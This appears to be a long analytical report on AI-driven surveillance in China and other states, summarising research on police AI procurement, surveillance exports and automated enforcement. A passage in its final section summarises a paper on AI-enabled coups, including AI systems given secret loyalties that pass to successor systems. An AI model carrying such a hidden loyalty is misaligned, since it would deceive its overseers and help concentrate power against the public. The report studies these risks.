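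Rinaldi and Mei also find that police forces have adopted AI unevenly, and that it shifts the system's vulnerabilities without removing them. One example of a new vulnerability is an unsecured web dashboard for monitoring foreigners in China, which NetAskari came across earlier in the year, according to *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* (Zheng, 2026). The dashboard had a search tab for files on journalists, and could combine records such as face scans at ski resorts and train seat numbers into a "holistic profile" of one person.

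A spy once had to get into hundreds of separate offices to see all the files, but a single breach of a merged system can expose them all. This is a serious weakness for a regime with a technically capable rival, whose intelligence service could find out whom the police are watching or quietly take its own agents off the list.

### The new cameras

China installed most of its street cameras in the mid-2010s and is now replacing them as they wear out. *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, 2026), a *Financial Times* report, draws on more than a dozen procurement documents and interviews with people familiar with the contracts. It traces the upgrade to a 2024 directive from the minister of public security, Wang Xiaohong. After a series of violent attacks in public places, he told police forces to modernise their equipment and move towards predicting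 trouble.

The attacks had exposed the same gap as the petitioner system. Minxin Pei, a political scientist who studies Chinese policing, told Olcott that the old network was bad at reading the intentions of people "not under explicit surveillance". The new equipment watches for types of behaviour as well as for particular people:

| | First generation | Upgrade since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| How police find footage | Supply a matching image, or watch the recordings | Type a description, such as "a woman wearing a red hat" |
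| What the cameras look for | Mainly known faces and number plates | Also crowds forming, people entering closed areas, erratic driving, someone lingering on a bridge |
| Where the analysis happens | Central data centres | Increasingly in the camera or on a local server |
| Known cost | About 300 billion yuan for the whole country | About 1 to 10 million yuan per district, in 12 tenders |

The text search works because the manufacturers, mainly Hikvision and Huawei, now build language models into their products. Police in Hangzhou, where Hikvision is based, already use these systems, and industry executives say the systems save a lot of time.

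The spending looks small so far. China has about 3,000 counties and urban districts. If each spent between 1 and 10 million yuan, the total would be 3 to 30 billion yuan, or 1% to 10% of what the first generation cost. This is a rough estimate, because twelve tenders are a tiny sample and a district may issue several. Small budgets can still fund ambitious upgrades, since a police force can keep its old cameras and replace only the servers behind them. In one tender, Yaodu in Sichuan paid 900,000 yuan for 175 high-definition cameras with software for spotting abnormal behaviour, or about 5,000 yuan per camera.

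Money is still a constraint. The new cameras can cost three times as much as older ones, and some local governments have paid late or not at all for equipment they already have. In 2024 Hikvision announced that it was withdrawing from five contracts in Xinjiang, and one person with direct knowledge blamed payment problems. A shortage of advanced chips is a smaller constraint. The cameras use small specialised chips, which Hikvision reportedly buys from a Shanghai company, so American controls on data-centre chips probably have little effect on them.

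Chinese companies and institutes promise much more. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent for a system that would warn police as soon as an incident began to develop and learn from recordings of any it missed. Similar proposals would combine street cameras with satellites, noise sensors, social media posts and reports from social services. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports that companies at a police-equipment expo in Beijing in June showed cameras that they said could measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation".

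Claims that software can detect people's motivations deserve little trust. Developers can check a crowd detector against the footage and correct it, but they have almost nothing to test a motivation detector against, because nobody has a reliable record of what thousands of suspects intended.

### What surveillance did to arrests and budgets

All of this equipment is too new for anyone to measure its effect on dissent. The older Golden Shield has been in use long enough to assess, and Xu's study is the most careful attempt to find out what it changed.

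Xu starts from a choice that every dictator faces between buying off the whole population with public services, which keeps moderate people from joining a protest, and finding and jailing the few determined opponents. In an invented example, services for a county cost 10 million yuan and policing costs 4 million, but unrest costs another 20 million if the police fail to find the organisers. Policing is then cheaper on average if the chance of finding them is above 70%. Better surveillance raises that chance, so Xu predicts that as surveillance improves, governments will arrest more opponents and spend less on everyone else.

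The Chinese government introduced Golden Shield in stages, which allowed Xu to compare places that had it with places that were still waiting. The method is called difference-in-differences. If arrests rose from two to five in counties with the new system, and from two to three in counties without it, the method assumes that the first group would also have seen a rise of one, and credits the system with the other two. Xu made two such comparisons:

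| | Databases and identity checks | Street cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the data | 1994–2007 | 2006–2017 |
| Places that had the system | Counties in about 40 prefectures that finished by 2005 | About 660 pilot counties, in three waves from 2008 to 2012 |
| Measure of repression | Spending on police, prosecutors and courts | Number of political prisoners |
| Effect on repression | Spending rose | Arrests rose |

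Counties with the system also spent less on welfare and agriculture and provided fewer public goods. The central government paid for most of the new equipment from a separate budget, so the equipment's cost does not fully explain the rise in security spending.

Causation could have run the other way, since local governments tend to buy more surveillance after protests. Xu controlled for each county's previous level of repression, and the results held. The camera comparison is the stronger of the two because the ministry spread the pilot counties fairly evenly across the provinces, and past political arrests did not predict which ones it chose. The other comparison uses the 40 prefectures that won an award for completing the first phase well, and their police chiefs may have been better at getting money anyway.

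The data on prisoners are sparse. Xu had 4,531 detentions nationwide over twelve years, or about one and a half per county, taken from lists that human rights organisations compile. These lists miss some detentions, and they don't include petitioners whom officers turn back at the station.

Xu also measured what governments did, and left open whether people protested less as a result. The finding supports the view that surveillance gives a ruler information about his opponents. Surveillance also carries a long-run risk for him, because a county that arrests organisers and cuts welfare may have fewer protests for years while giving more residents a reason to join one.

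### November 2022

Surveillance in China was probably at its most intense during the Covid pandemic, when health codes on people's phones decided whether they could enter a shop or leave a city. This surveillance did not prevent the largest wave of political protest in decades. On 24 November 2022 a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people, and many Chinese people believed that lockdown barriers had delayed the rescue. A crowd gathered in Urumqi the next night. Within days, students and residents in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities were protesting with blank sheets of paper.

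The first of these crowds formed in Xinjiang, the most heavily policed region of the country. By most accounts it was largely Han Chinese, the ethnic majority, whereas the campaign there had concentrated on Turkic Muslims. The protesters elsewhere were also mostly people whom the police had no reason to watch. The system can detect a petitioner on a list when he buys a ticket, but a student who walks out of her dormitory to join a vigil doesn't need one. The police also had hardly any organisation to infiltrate, because millions of people had the same grievance and saw the same videos at the same time.

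On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the Covid rules. The protests probably hastened this, but they were not the only cause. Beijing had already loosened some rules on 11 November, two weeks before the fire, and the policy was under growing economic and administrative strain, as Anastasopoulos and Lian note in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*.

Surveillance helped the police much more after the protests than during them. Protesters told foreign journalists that officers called or visited them within days, apparently because their phones had been near the gatherings. In Beijing and Shanghai, police stopped people on the street and searched their phones for foreign apps. Some detainees spent months in custody. No lasting movement emerged, but this may be due as much to the end of the lockdowns, which removed the main grievance, as to the policing.

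So the system was poor at predicting protests but good at identifying who had been there. The new cameras improve both abilities, but their text search could matter more than their crowd alerts. An alert about a growing crowd would have added little in Shanghai, where police reached the first vigil within hours and the crowd still came back the next day. Blank sheets of paper got past the censors in 2022, but an officer with the new software could type "person holding a sheet of white paper" and get the footage from every upgraded camera in the district.

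This should deter people from joining the next protest, and research also suggests that facial recognition reduces unrest. The deterrent is strongest when the crowd is small enough for the police to punish everyone in it.

### Crime, and what people say about the cameras

The Chinese government describes all this as a public service. *AI-empowered safety* (2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8% in 2025 and calls AI a main driver of the country's growing safety. Its examples include robots that direct traffic in the city of Wuxi, robotic dogs that deal with explosives, and software that spots likely fraud.

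Some of the benefit is real. Olcott, who is no advocate for the system, reports that the camera networks have improved road safety and the response to fires and floods. But a one-year fall in crime doesn't show what caused it. The police count the cases themselves, and the magazine does not compare cities that adopted AI early with late adopters, as Xu did for Golden Shield.

The government also treats spreading rumours as a crime. According to Beijing Review, police investigated more than 170 cases of online rumours created with AI in the first half of 2026. Some of these rumours were no doubt false and harmful, but the authorities can also use an accusation of spreading rumours to silence a critic.

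Hong Kong is now openly combining ordinary policing with political control. On 16 November 2026 its police switched on facial recognition across SmartView, the city's camera network. *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (Zhao, 2026) quotes police assurances that officers will review whatever the software flags and that the force will keep personal data for no more than six months. The same police statement lists national security among the network's purposes, a term that covers political offences in Hong Kong.

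Surveys have usually found that most Chinese respondents accept state surveillance. If their answers are sincere, the regime will lose less support from false alarms than its critics expect. But respondents who fear the state may hide their objections.

Researchers have a partial remedy, the list experiment. They give one group four harmless statements and ask only how many each person agrees with. A second group gets the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I object to the police cameras in my street". If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 40% of people object, though no individual has admitted it. Even with a thousand people in each group, the margin of error would typically be about nine percentage points either way.

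A list experiment also can't correct for what people don't know about surveillance. Someone who has seen only news about lost children and caught thieves may sincerely approve of the cameras, and change her mind on learning how the police used them in Xinjiang. *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) reports two survey experiments on more than 2,000 people, which studied how reactions depend on how intrusive the surveillance is and on whether people know that the state intends it as a means of control. If that knowledge changes their reactions, public support for surveillance depends partly on censorship of news about it.

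The regime may depend less on people's approval than on their habit of obeying. In *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) argue that constant monitoring makes people follow everyday rules because they watch themselves and one another, without an officer stepping in. They also argue that the effect fades as people get used to the cameras and notice that breaking a rule seldom has consequences. To maintain the effect, the police would have to act on more of the violations that cameras record. AI greatly reduces the work of monitoring, but so far most enforcement still requires officers.

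## Whether demand for surveillance drives Chinese AI innovation

Economists have long expected dictatorships to innovate less. New industries create wealth and influence outside the ruler's control, so he has a reason to hold them back, and entrepreneurs invest less when the state can take what they build. If so, an authoritarian AI power would tend to fall behind a democratic one. Facial recognition could be an exception, because rulers want it for surveillance. If police orders make AI companies more inventive, and their inventions make the police more effective, spending on repression would help fund the technology the regime needs to keep up with its rival.

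Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested both halves of this idea in China. (The censorship study by Cao, Li and Yue shares the title but is a different piece of work.)

### Whether unrest makes the police buy AI

The group combined three sets of records. To measure unrest, they used GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports, and found 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. To track purchases, they searched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial-recognition AI. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 contracts with these companies. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system for at least 30 million people. To measure innovation, the group counted the new software that companies must register with the Ministry of Industry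 and Information Technology.

Comparing restless cities with quiet ones would be misleading, since big cities have more protests and also more money. The main regression therefore compares each prefecture, an administrative unit between a province and a county, with itself at other times:

AI purchases in quarter *t* + 1 = β × unrest in quarter *t* + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls + error

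The prefecture effect absorbs anything constant about a place, and the quarter effect absorbs anything that happened nationwide, such as a new national policy. The controls cover local income, population, tax revenue and the AI the police already had. With these accounted for, β measures how much more AI the police buy after a quarter with more unrest than usual for that place.

One standard deviation more unrest (a standard deviation measures how much a figure typically varies) led to about 0.20 standard deviations more AI procurement. By the paper's summary statistics, that is about 0.7 more contracts for 18 more events. The average prefecture had 1.7 police AI contracts and 2.4 events a quarter. The conversion is rough because an average of 2.4 implies nearly 20,000 events in total, about twice the 9,267 given in the text. Purchases rose only slightly before unrest, jumped in the quarter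 after it and then faded, which suggests that the police were reacting rather than planning ahead.

A third factor might still drive both unrest and purchases. For example, an ambitious local leader might seize farmland, which causes protests, and also like new technology. To address this, the group used the weather as what economists call an instrumental variable. A thunderstorm may keep would-be protesters at home, but it is unlikely to affect the police's software orders in any other way. If orders rise and fall with the part of unrest that weather explains, then unrest is probably causing them.

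The group took 18 weather measures from 260 stations and combined them with one another and with an indicator of whether unrest broke out elsewhere in China on the same day. An algorithm called LASSO, which discards variables that predict little, selected the combinations that best predicted local unrest. One of the strongest was thunder on a day of unrest elsewhere. With the selected combinations as the instrument, the estimated effect rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

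That larger figure deserves less weight than the 0.20. The procedure splits the data at random, so the estimate depends on the split, and the published figures come from a single split. Across 100 splits, the median estimate was 0.241. Weather alone also predicted local unrest only weakly, so the instrument relies on days when people were also protesting elsewhere, which may not be typical. Weather alone did not predict AI purchases, which is reassuring because it means storms probably don't affect police orders directly.

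The news reports are another possible weakness, since China censors its media. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors have generally left local unrest alone, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. They also found similar levels of unrest in other sources, such as Radio Free Asia. Their defence is reasonable, because only a rather odd pattern of censorship would make police orders appear to jump just after unrest.

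Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest, an increase of about 0.43 standard deviations. A year after buying AI, police forces were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks.

### Whether the AI reduced later unrest

The group tested whether the same protest-friendly weather produced less unrest in places where the police had already bought more AI. Comparing unrest before and after a purchase would not show whether the AI worked, because the police buy it where they expect trouble.

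Police AI reduced the unrest associated with weather favourable to protest. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable came with 0.92 standard deviations more unrest. Where the stock was one standard deviation above average, the increase was about 0.69, a quarter smaller. More AI and more cameras together cut the effect of weather by at least half, while cameras alone made no measurable difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks made no clear difference, which is evidence against the idea that well-run cities buy more technology and also have fewer protests.

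The benefit to the police appeared only when conditions favoured protest, so the result does not mean that AI cuts unrest by a quarter overall. In average weather, an extra standard deviation of police AI had almost no effect on unrest (less than 0.01 standard deviations). The evidence is also only moderately strong, because the effect passes the usual 5% test in two of the four versions of the regression and only the looser 10% test in the other two.

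In average weather, places with more AI and more cameras had about 0.25 standard deviations more unrest, presumably because the police had bought the equipment where unrest was common. According to the regression's coefficients, the combination was associated with less unrest only when the weather was at least 0.43 standard deviations more favourable to protest than usual.

Censorship is a bigger concern for this result than for the one on purchases. A local government that buys a lot of AI may also put more pressure on reporters, so some of the apparent fall in unrest could be a fall in reporting. The similar results for protests, demands and threats make this less likely but don't rule it out. The data also end before the protests of November 2022, and an effect on scattered local unrest is weak evidence of how AI would affect nationwide protests like those.

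### Whether police contracts made companies more inventive

To test the second half of the loop, the group followed companies before and after they won their first police contract in a place with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. They call such contracts politically motivated but acknowledge that nobody can observe the motive. Two years later, these companies had produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About five of the ten were for commercial customers, three or four were for governments, and the rest had no clear customer. Before the contract, these companies' output had not been rising faster than that of other companies.

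Any government contract in a city with unrest might have had the same effect, by bringing money or political connections. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared the police contractors with companies that had won contracts from other public bodies, such as hospitals, in the same places. The police contractors still produced 4 to 10 more products, depending on the version of the comparison. The version that controls for company size and contract value gives an extra 4.0 products with a standard error of 3.8, so the true difference could be zero. The researchers think controlling for contract value is too strict, because money is one of the ways a contract helps. That is fair, but it leaves open how much of the gain would follow any large order, whoever placed it.

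Software registrations are an imperfect measure of innovation. The registration data included all 103 releases listed in the share prospectus of Megvii, a large facial-recognition company, and companies with more registered software are also worth more on the stock market. But a registration does not show whether anybody used the product or whether it was good, and a company with police customers in ten cities might register many similar versions. Counting only new products and major upgrades gave similar results, which answers part of this objection. The researchers describe the products as generally small inventions rather than breakthroughs. The split between government and commercial software is less certain than the total, because the model that sorted products by customer was right only about 72% of the time.

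Police contractors also became roughly three times as likely to start exporting, which the researchers take as a sign that their products were internationally competitive. But only 1% of the companies with politically motivated contracts exported anything between 2014 and 2021, while the regression estimates an increase of 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points. The estimated increase can exceed the total because the regression gives more weight to companies with many subsidiaries, so a few large corporate groups may account for much of the result.

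The contracts did not seem to harm other facial-recognition companies, whose output held steady or rose. The data cannot show whether the contracts drew money and engineers away from other kinds of AI, because they cover only facial-recognition companies.

### How strong the loop is

Beraja and colleagues describe a possible equilibrium in which AI entrenches the regime and the regime's spending keeps AI advancing. They do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI development depends mainly on repression. They expect the loop to hold only if it outweighs the usual drawbacks of dictatorship, such as the risk of expropriation.

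The estimates also suggest that the loop partly slows itself. In the average prefecture, favourable weather raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations, and the police respond by buying about 0.18 standard deviations more AI (0.92 × 0.20). Where the police already have an extra standard deviation of AI, the same weather raises unrest by only 0.69 standard deviations, and purchases rise by about 0.14. So the better the AI works, the less new AI the police order in response to unrest. The loop would need another source of demand to keep going, such as a leadership that wants total control even without unrest.

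The paper describes similar loops in Soviet aerospace and in the chemical industry of imperial Germany, where regimes paid for technology that strengthened them. Both regimes fell, Germany's in 1918 and the Soviet Union's in 1991. The paper also notes that democracies have loops of their own. DARPA, an American military research agency, paid for work that led to the internet. In a world with two AI powers, the democratic one can therefore also turn security spending into commercial technology, so a loop in China does not show that China has the advantage.

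### Why police data might help companies

A police contract gives a facial-recognition company data as well as money. The company needs repeated video of the same faces from different angles, and in China the police have far more of it than any company could collect. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman asked in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022) whether access to this data leads to commercial products.

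In their model, a company's commercial output is a function *F*(*d*g, *d*p, *s*, *n*) of four main inputs. *d*g is government data, *d*p is private data, *s* is other inputs that products can share, such as tools for managing large datasets, and *n* is inputs they cannot share, such as an engineer's time. Government data helps commercial products directly, because a company that has trained an algorithm on street video for the police can adapt it for a shop that wants to track customers. Handling so much data also teaches the company useful skills. But engineers working on the police contract are not available to work for the shop, and the company may collect less data of its own. The net effect could be positive, zero or negative, so it has to be measured.

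To separate the effect of the data from the other benefits of a contract, they compared police contractors with one another. A contract counted as data-rich if the police were in a prefecture with an above-median number of high-resolution cameras per person, and data-scarce otherwise. Over three years, companies with data-rich contracts produced about two more commercial products than companies with data-scarce ones. They also produced more government software, so the police work had not crowded out the commercial work.

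Cameras per person are only a stand-in for the data a company received, and prefectures with many cameras differ in other ways too. The study tested and rejected several alternative explanations, including capital, reputation and connections with local officials. Two extra products are also fewer than the five that *AI-tocracy* attributes to a police contract over a shorter period. The two studies make different comparisons, so their figures aren't exactly comparable, but data is probably only part of what a contract provides.

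In a 2021 discussion of the study, the economist Matilde Bombardini credited it and a companion paper as the first to show that government purchases of AI have important spillovers to commercial AI. Nearly all the evidence in this section comes from one group of economists using one set of contracts, so a mistake in how they matched companies to contracts could affect several of the findings. An earlier version of the data study, a 2021 working paper by the same three authors, is more cautious about the benefits. It warns that a surveillance state's demand for AI may promote growth but can also distort innovation, crowd out resources and infringe civil liberties.

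### Sales of surveillance abroad

Foreign demand for surveillance could keep driving Chinese AI innovation when Chinese police forces buy less. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. China sold to 83 of the hundred largest economies and the United States to 57.

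Compared with its exports of other advanced technologies, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American companies' sales showed no such difference. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest, much as Chinese police forces bought more when there was unrest at home. The group found no such pattern in these countries' purchases from American companies or in mature democracies' purchases from China.

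The evidence that these imports entrench foreign regimes is much weaker. Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported an above-median amount of Chinese AI during periods of high unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. If imports made no difference and the six transitions were distributed at random, the high-import group would have at most one about 11% of the time. Countries that bought Chinese AI during unrest also tended to hold worse elections afterwards. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the AI caused this decline, and suggest that the imports and the worse elections may both result from a government's decision to tighten control. They found a similar, though noisier, decline among countries that bought American AI, so a government that wants these tools may be able to get them from either AI power.

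Exports look too small to pay for much innovation. Only about 5% of Chinese deals have a known price, and the median of those was $22.5 million. At that price, 250 deals over 14 years would come to about $400 million a year, while China's first generation of street cameras cost more than $40 billion. The group is concerned about the politics of these exports rather than the revenue. In a 2024 commentary, three of its members called for careful regulation so that facial recognition could spread without helping countries become more autocratic.

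### Whether the loop holds for language models

*AI-tocracy* covers a period when facial recognition was one of the most important fields in AI. The race between the two AI powers is now mainly about large language models, and the companies that build them have different money, data and customers:

| | Facial recognition: SenseTime, Hikvision | Language models: DeepSeek, Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Investors, and sales to police, city governments and businesses | A hedge fund for DeepSeek's early models; online shopping and cloud computing for Alibaba |
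| Most valuable training data | Video of faces, much of it in police hands | Public text and computer code, and the answers of other models |
| Main customers | Police, city governments, shops and offices | App users, software developers and businesses |
| Scarcest input | Good data | Computing power |

The largest difference is probably in money. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan over three years on cloud computing and AI infrastructure. That is more than the entire first generation of street cameras cost, and more than ten times the highest rough estimate for replacing them. The camera figures leave out much of what the police spend on AI, but police orders would have to be far larger than the camera spending to matter much to a company investing on Alibaba's scale.

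Government data also seems to help language-model companies less than it helped facial-recognition companies, which had no good substitute for police video. The police hold a lot of text, including case files, petitions and intercepted messages, but a company can train a capable general model without any of it. Some of the most useful training data for Chinese language models may even come from the United States, if Anthropic is right that Chinese companies have copied its models by collecting millions of their answers. Eddie Yang's censorship study also suggests that repression can make text less useful as training data.

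Government data could become more valuable later. Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said that government agencies controlled 80% of the country's data. Medical records, tax files and court documents could help a company build specialised models for hospitals or courts. A company might get access to them by winning a government contract, as facial-recognition companies did. But that benefit would come from government data in general and would have little to do with repression.

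Chinese police use language models. Hikvision and Huawei build them into the text search of new street cameras, and Reuters reported in 2025 that Chinese military units had issued tenders that mentioned DeepSeek. But a tender that mentions a model is weak evidence that the model's developer earns money from the deal. Many of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models are open-weight, so a police force can run one without paying the developer, and the money goes to the company that installs it and supplies the servers. Huawei and Hikvision therefore have more to gain than DeepSeek from police demand for language models.

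Some companies fall between the two groups. SenseTime, which built its business on facial recognition, has moved into generative AI, so it could use engineers and income from its surveillance business to develop language models. Z.ai has raised money from Chinese city government investment funds. The state therefore has some connection to Chinese language models. But city governments invest in AI companies for many reasons, including local growth, and these investments are not police purchases.

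So for language models, one half of the loop probably holds without the other. Better models should still help the police, whether or not the police paid for them, but the evidence that police demand makes the models better is much weaker than it was for facial recognition. The most direct test would be to repeat the *AI-tocracy* method with tenders since 2023, and check whether companies that win security contracts later release more capable models than similar companies that don't. Counting registered software would be a poor measure, because one very good model matters more than fifty ordinary ones.

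### What an AI race adds

Police demand for facial recognition arose without an AI race. The contracts in *AI-tocracy* predate the American chip controls, and local unrest was enough to produce them. The studies therefore cannot show what rivalry adds, though there are good reasons to expect that it adds something.

A rival AI power could sustain demand for surveillance AI when there are no protests. Police who buy AI because of protests have less reason to buy it once the protests stop, but a foreign power that the leadership regards as permanently hostile gives them a lasting reason. Party doctrine treats foreign and domestic threats as connected, so a police chief can justify a new system in a city that has had no protests for years. It is unclear how much this would increase spending, since local governments that already struggle to pay for their cameras would still be short of money.

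The larger effect is probably on AI in general. A government that fears falling behind has a reason to subsidise chips, data centres and model developers far beyond what the police could use, and to treat entrepreneurs better. Beraja and colleagues suggest that a ruler who needs AI for political control may find it easier to promise innovators not to take their property. As an example of the risk innovators otherwise face, they cite Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, who disappeared from public view for months after angering the Party. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma and other business leaders, including DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng, to a televised meeting. Economic growth and competition with the United States explain that invitation better than policing does.

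The AI race can also draw resources away from surveillance. China is short of advanced chips and has a limited number of experienced AI engineers, and engineers who are training a frontier model are not building tools for the police. American restrictions can have mixed effects too. In 2019 the United States put Hikvision, SenseTime and several similar companies on a trade blacklist over their role in Xinjiang. This made it harder for them to buy American technology, but it may also have made them more dependent on Chinese government customers.

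Police orders for facial recognition helped pay for commercial products. Language models seem to be funded mostly by commercial companies and a government worried about its rival, and the police can then use them cheaply. If so, falling unrest would do little to slow the development of the technology that the police receive, but a collapse in private investment or a long truce in the AI race might slow it.

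## Whether AI frees a ruler from dependence on soldiers, officials and workers

A camera can find a protester, but someone still has to arrest him, and that person can refuse. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's ruling party, the SED. According to *9 October in Leipzig*, 8,000 members of the security forces were waiting, and people had heard rumours of tanks and an order to shoot. Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989* reports that the police chief suggested a retreat when he saw the size of the crowd. Nobody could reach the party leader, Erich Honecker, by telephone, so the acting party secretary in Leipzig revoked the order to intervene on his own authority. The forces withdrew at 6.35 p.m., and a month later the Berlin Wall opened.

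The German broadcaster DW suggests that the size of the Leipzig crowd overwhelmed the security forces, who had prepared for violence and did not know how to respond to a peaceful protest. Troops had crushed the East German uprising of 1953, and Chinese soldiers had fired on protesters in Beijing four months earlier. A ruler can survive some refusals as long as enough people obey. When the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the Beijing protesters, the leadership used other commanders.

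In Leipzig, people on the spot had to decide because Berlin did not answer. An automated force would have followed whatever instructions someone had given it in advance, including what to do if no answer came.

Rulers also need officials, who keep records and collect taxes, and workers, who produce what the state taxes. Workers can threaten even a government with plenty of oil money. Iranian oil workers went on strike in late 1978, exports fell to almost nothing by the end of the year, and the shah left the country in January 1979.

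### The argument that AI can replace them

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that this need has protected democracies as well as dictators' rivals. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a very small group or even one person might be able to take over a country.

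"AI-Enabled Coups", a 2025 paper, describes three ways AI could free a ruler from dependence on other people. A head of state could put AI systems loyal only to him into the army and the civil service. A developer could give a seemingly neutral system a secret loyalty to one person, and the system might pass that loyalty on to later systems it helped to build. A few people could also keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or break into computers. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, so the plotters might need to automate only a small part of the army.

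The paper is mainly about seizing power, so it is only partly reassuring for a dictator who already has it. An AI army loyal to him alone would protect him from mutiny. But a minister who wanted to replace him would benefit just as much from AI systems secretly loyal to the minister, or from private access to the best systems.

Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, makes a similar argument about the police. As an example of the hesitation that machines would lack, he cites South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. An opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked whether he was ashamed, and he backed down. Tokson adds that human employees can record abuses and tell outsiders about them.

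### A state that lives on AI revenue

Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) compares advanced AI with oil. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has much more reason to educate them and keep them healthy than one that lives on oil. Many oil states neglect their people, a pattern economists call the resource curse. If AI did most of the work, governments would get their money from AI companies and the firms that use AI. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

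Rulers with resource wealth do not always neglect their people. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two poor autocracies that each came to earn slightly over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small entourage kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did.

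Drago and Laine reply that AI would remove that threat, because the state could spot nearly all serious opposition and drones could defeat an armed uprising. They also think a ruler who had bought off his people could always go back to repressing them. They conclude that autocracies will neglect their citizens if AI replaces human labour, and that democracy is probably necessary to avoid this.

A government that can rely on AI revenue instead of its citizens' taxes may treat them worse, which gives them more reason to revolt, so it is safe only if it can stop a revolt. Oil revenue did not save the shah of Iran, because people still had to pump the oil. AI revenue would be more secure only once machines also ran the power stations, chip factories and data centres, which is much further off than automating office work.

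China's government is still far from being able to fund itself without its people. Personal income tax brings in only about 8% of its tax revenue, but its largest tax, on value added, depends on what people make and buy. Rivalry with another AI power might speed up the move away from that dependence. Drago and Laine point out that a state that taxed its AI companies to support people without work could fall behind one that put the money into more AI. Both powers would face that pressure, though voters in the democracy could resist it.

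### Enforcement systems already in use

Russia's electronic military register shows how much a state can automate with an ordinary database and fixed rules. An official used to have to deliver a summons on paper, and The Moscow Times' *Russian Army Fully Launches Digital Call-Up System* (2025) notes that this made the draft easy to avoid. *Delivery of conscription summonses*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), describes the new system. A man loses the right to leave Russia on the day a recruitment office enters his summons in the register. After seven days the law treats the summons as delivered. If he has not appeared 20 days after the date on the summons, he can no longer drive, borrow money, register a car or property, or set up as a sole trader.

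The first known case of these further bans came from Kaliningrad, according to Meduza's *В России начали накладывать «пакетные» ограничения на призывников через реестр повесток* (2026). In November 2025, a man ignored an electronic notice that only asked him to update his details, and the register automatically generated five bans 20 days after the appointment. The rights group that published the case doubted that the tax office, the property registry and the traffic police would all enforce them.

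Enforcement has since become stricter. Meduza's *Russia has shifted to a year-round conscription system* (2026) reports that in March lawyers began hearing from more people who could not get a driving licence or transfer property, and that cases of men stopped at airports, once isolated, became weekly. Many men still get out. Pressorg24's *В России начали ограничивать выезд запасников за границу по решениям военкоматов* (2026) reports that between 18 and 31 August, 73 conscripts who had tried to leave contacted Idite Lesom ("Get Lost"), a group that helps Russians avoid military service, and 50 of them had crossed the border. These men are not a random sample, so the true share who get out could be higher or lower.

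The register also contains errors that are hard to notice. Pressorg24 describes a 24-year-old reservist who was listed as absent even though he had answered his summons. He saw no travel ban in the register before his trip and learned of it at passport control in Krasnodar. The register also cannot make anyone fight. In March 2026, 101 conscripts asked Idite Lesom for help to desert. They made 40% of these requests, up from 10–15% a year earlier.

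Iran has automated less of its enforcement. In March 2025 a United Nations fact-finding mission described Nazer, a phone app that lets police and approved members of the public report women without headscarves in cars, taxis and even ambulances. The user enters the number plate, place and time, and the system texts the vehicle's owner a warning that police may impound it. Police also use cameras to identify women, but officers still have to take the car away. The app has increased the number of people involved in enforcement by recruiting volunteers as informers.

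China's best-known blacklist is for people who fail to comply with court judgments, mostly by not paying debts. Once a court adds someone's name, airline and high-speed rail booking systems block that person from buying tickets. The authorities said they had blocked about 27 million air ticket purchases by mid-2019. Critics can also end up on the list. The investigative journalist Liu Hu could not buy a plane ticket after he lost a defamation case and a court blacklisted him.

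Patrol robots do less than their appearance suggests. Tokson writes that some Chinese models scan faces for wanted people and follow anyone they recognise until the police arrive, while others can knock a suspect over or fire a net. The robots work without human input most of the time. A photograph published with Rinaldi and Mei's study shows robots with all-round cameras patrolling a park in Beijing in June 2026.

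| | What the system does by itself | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
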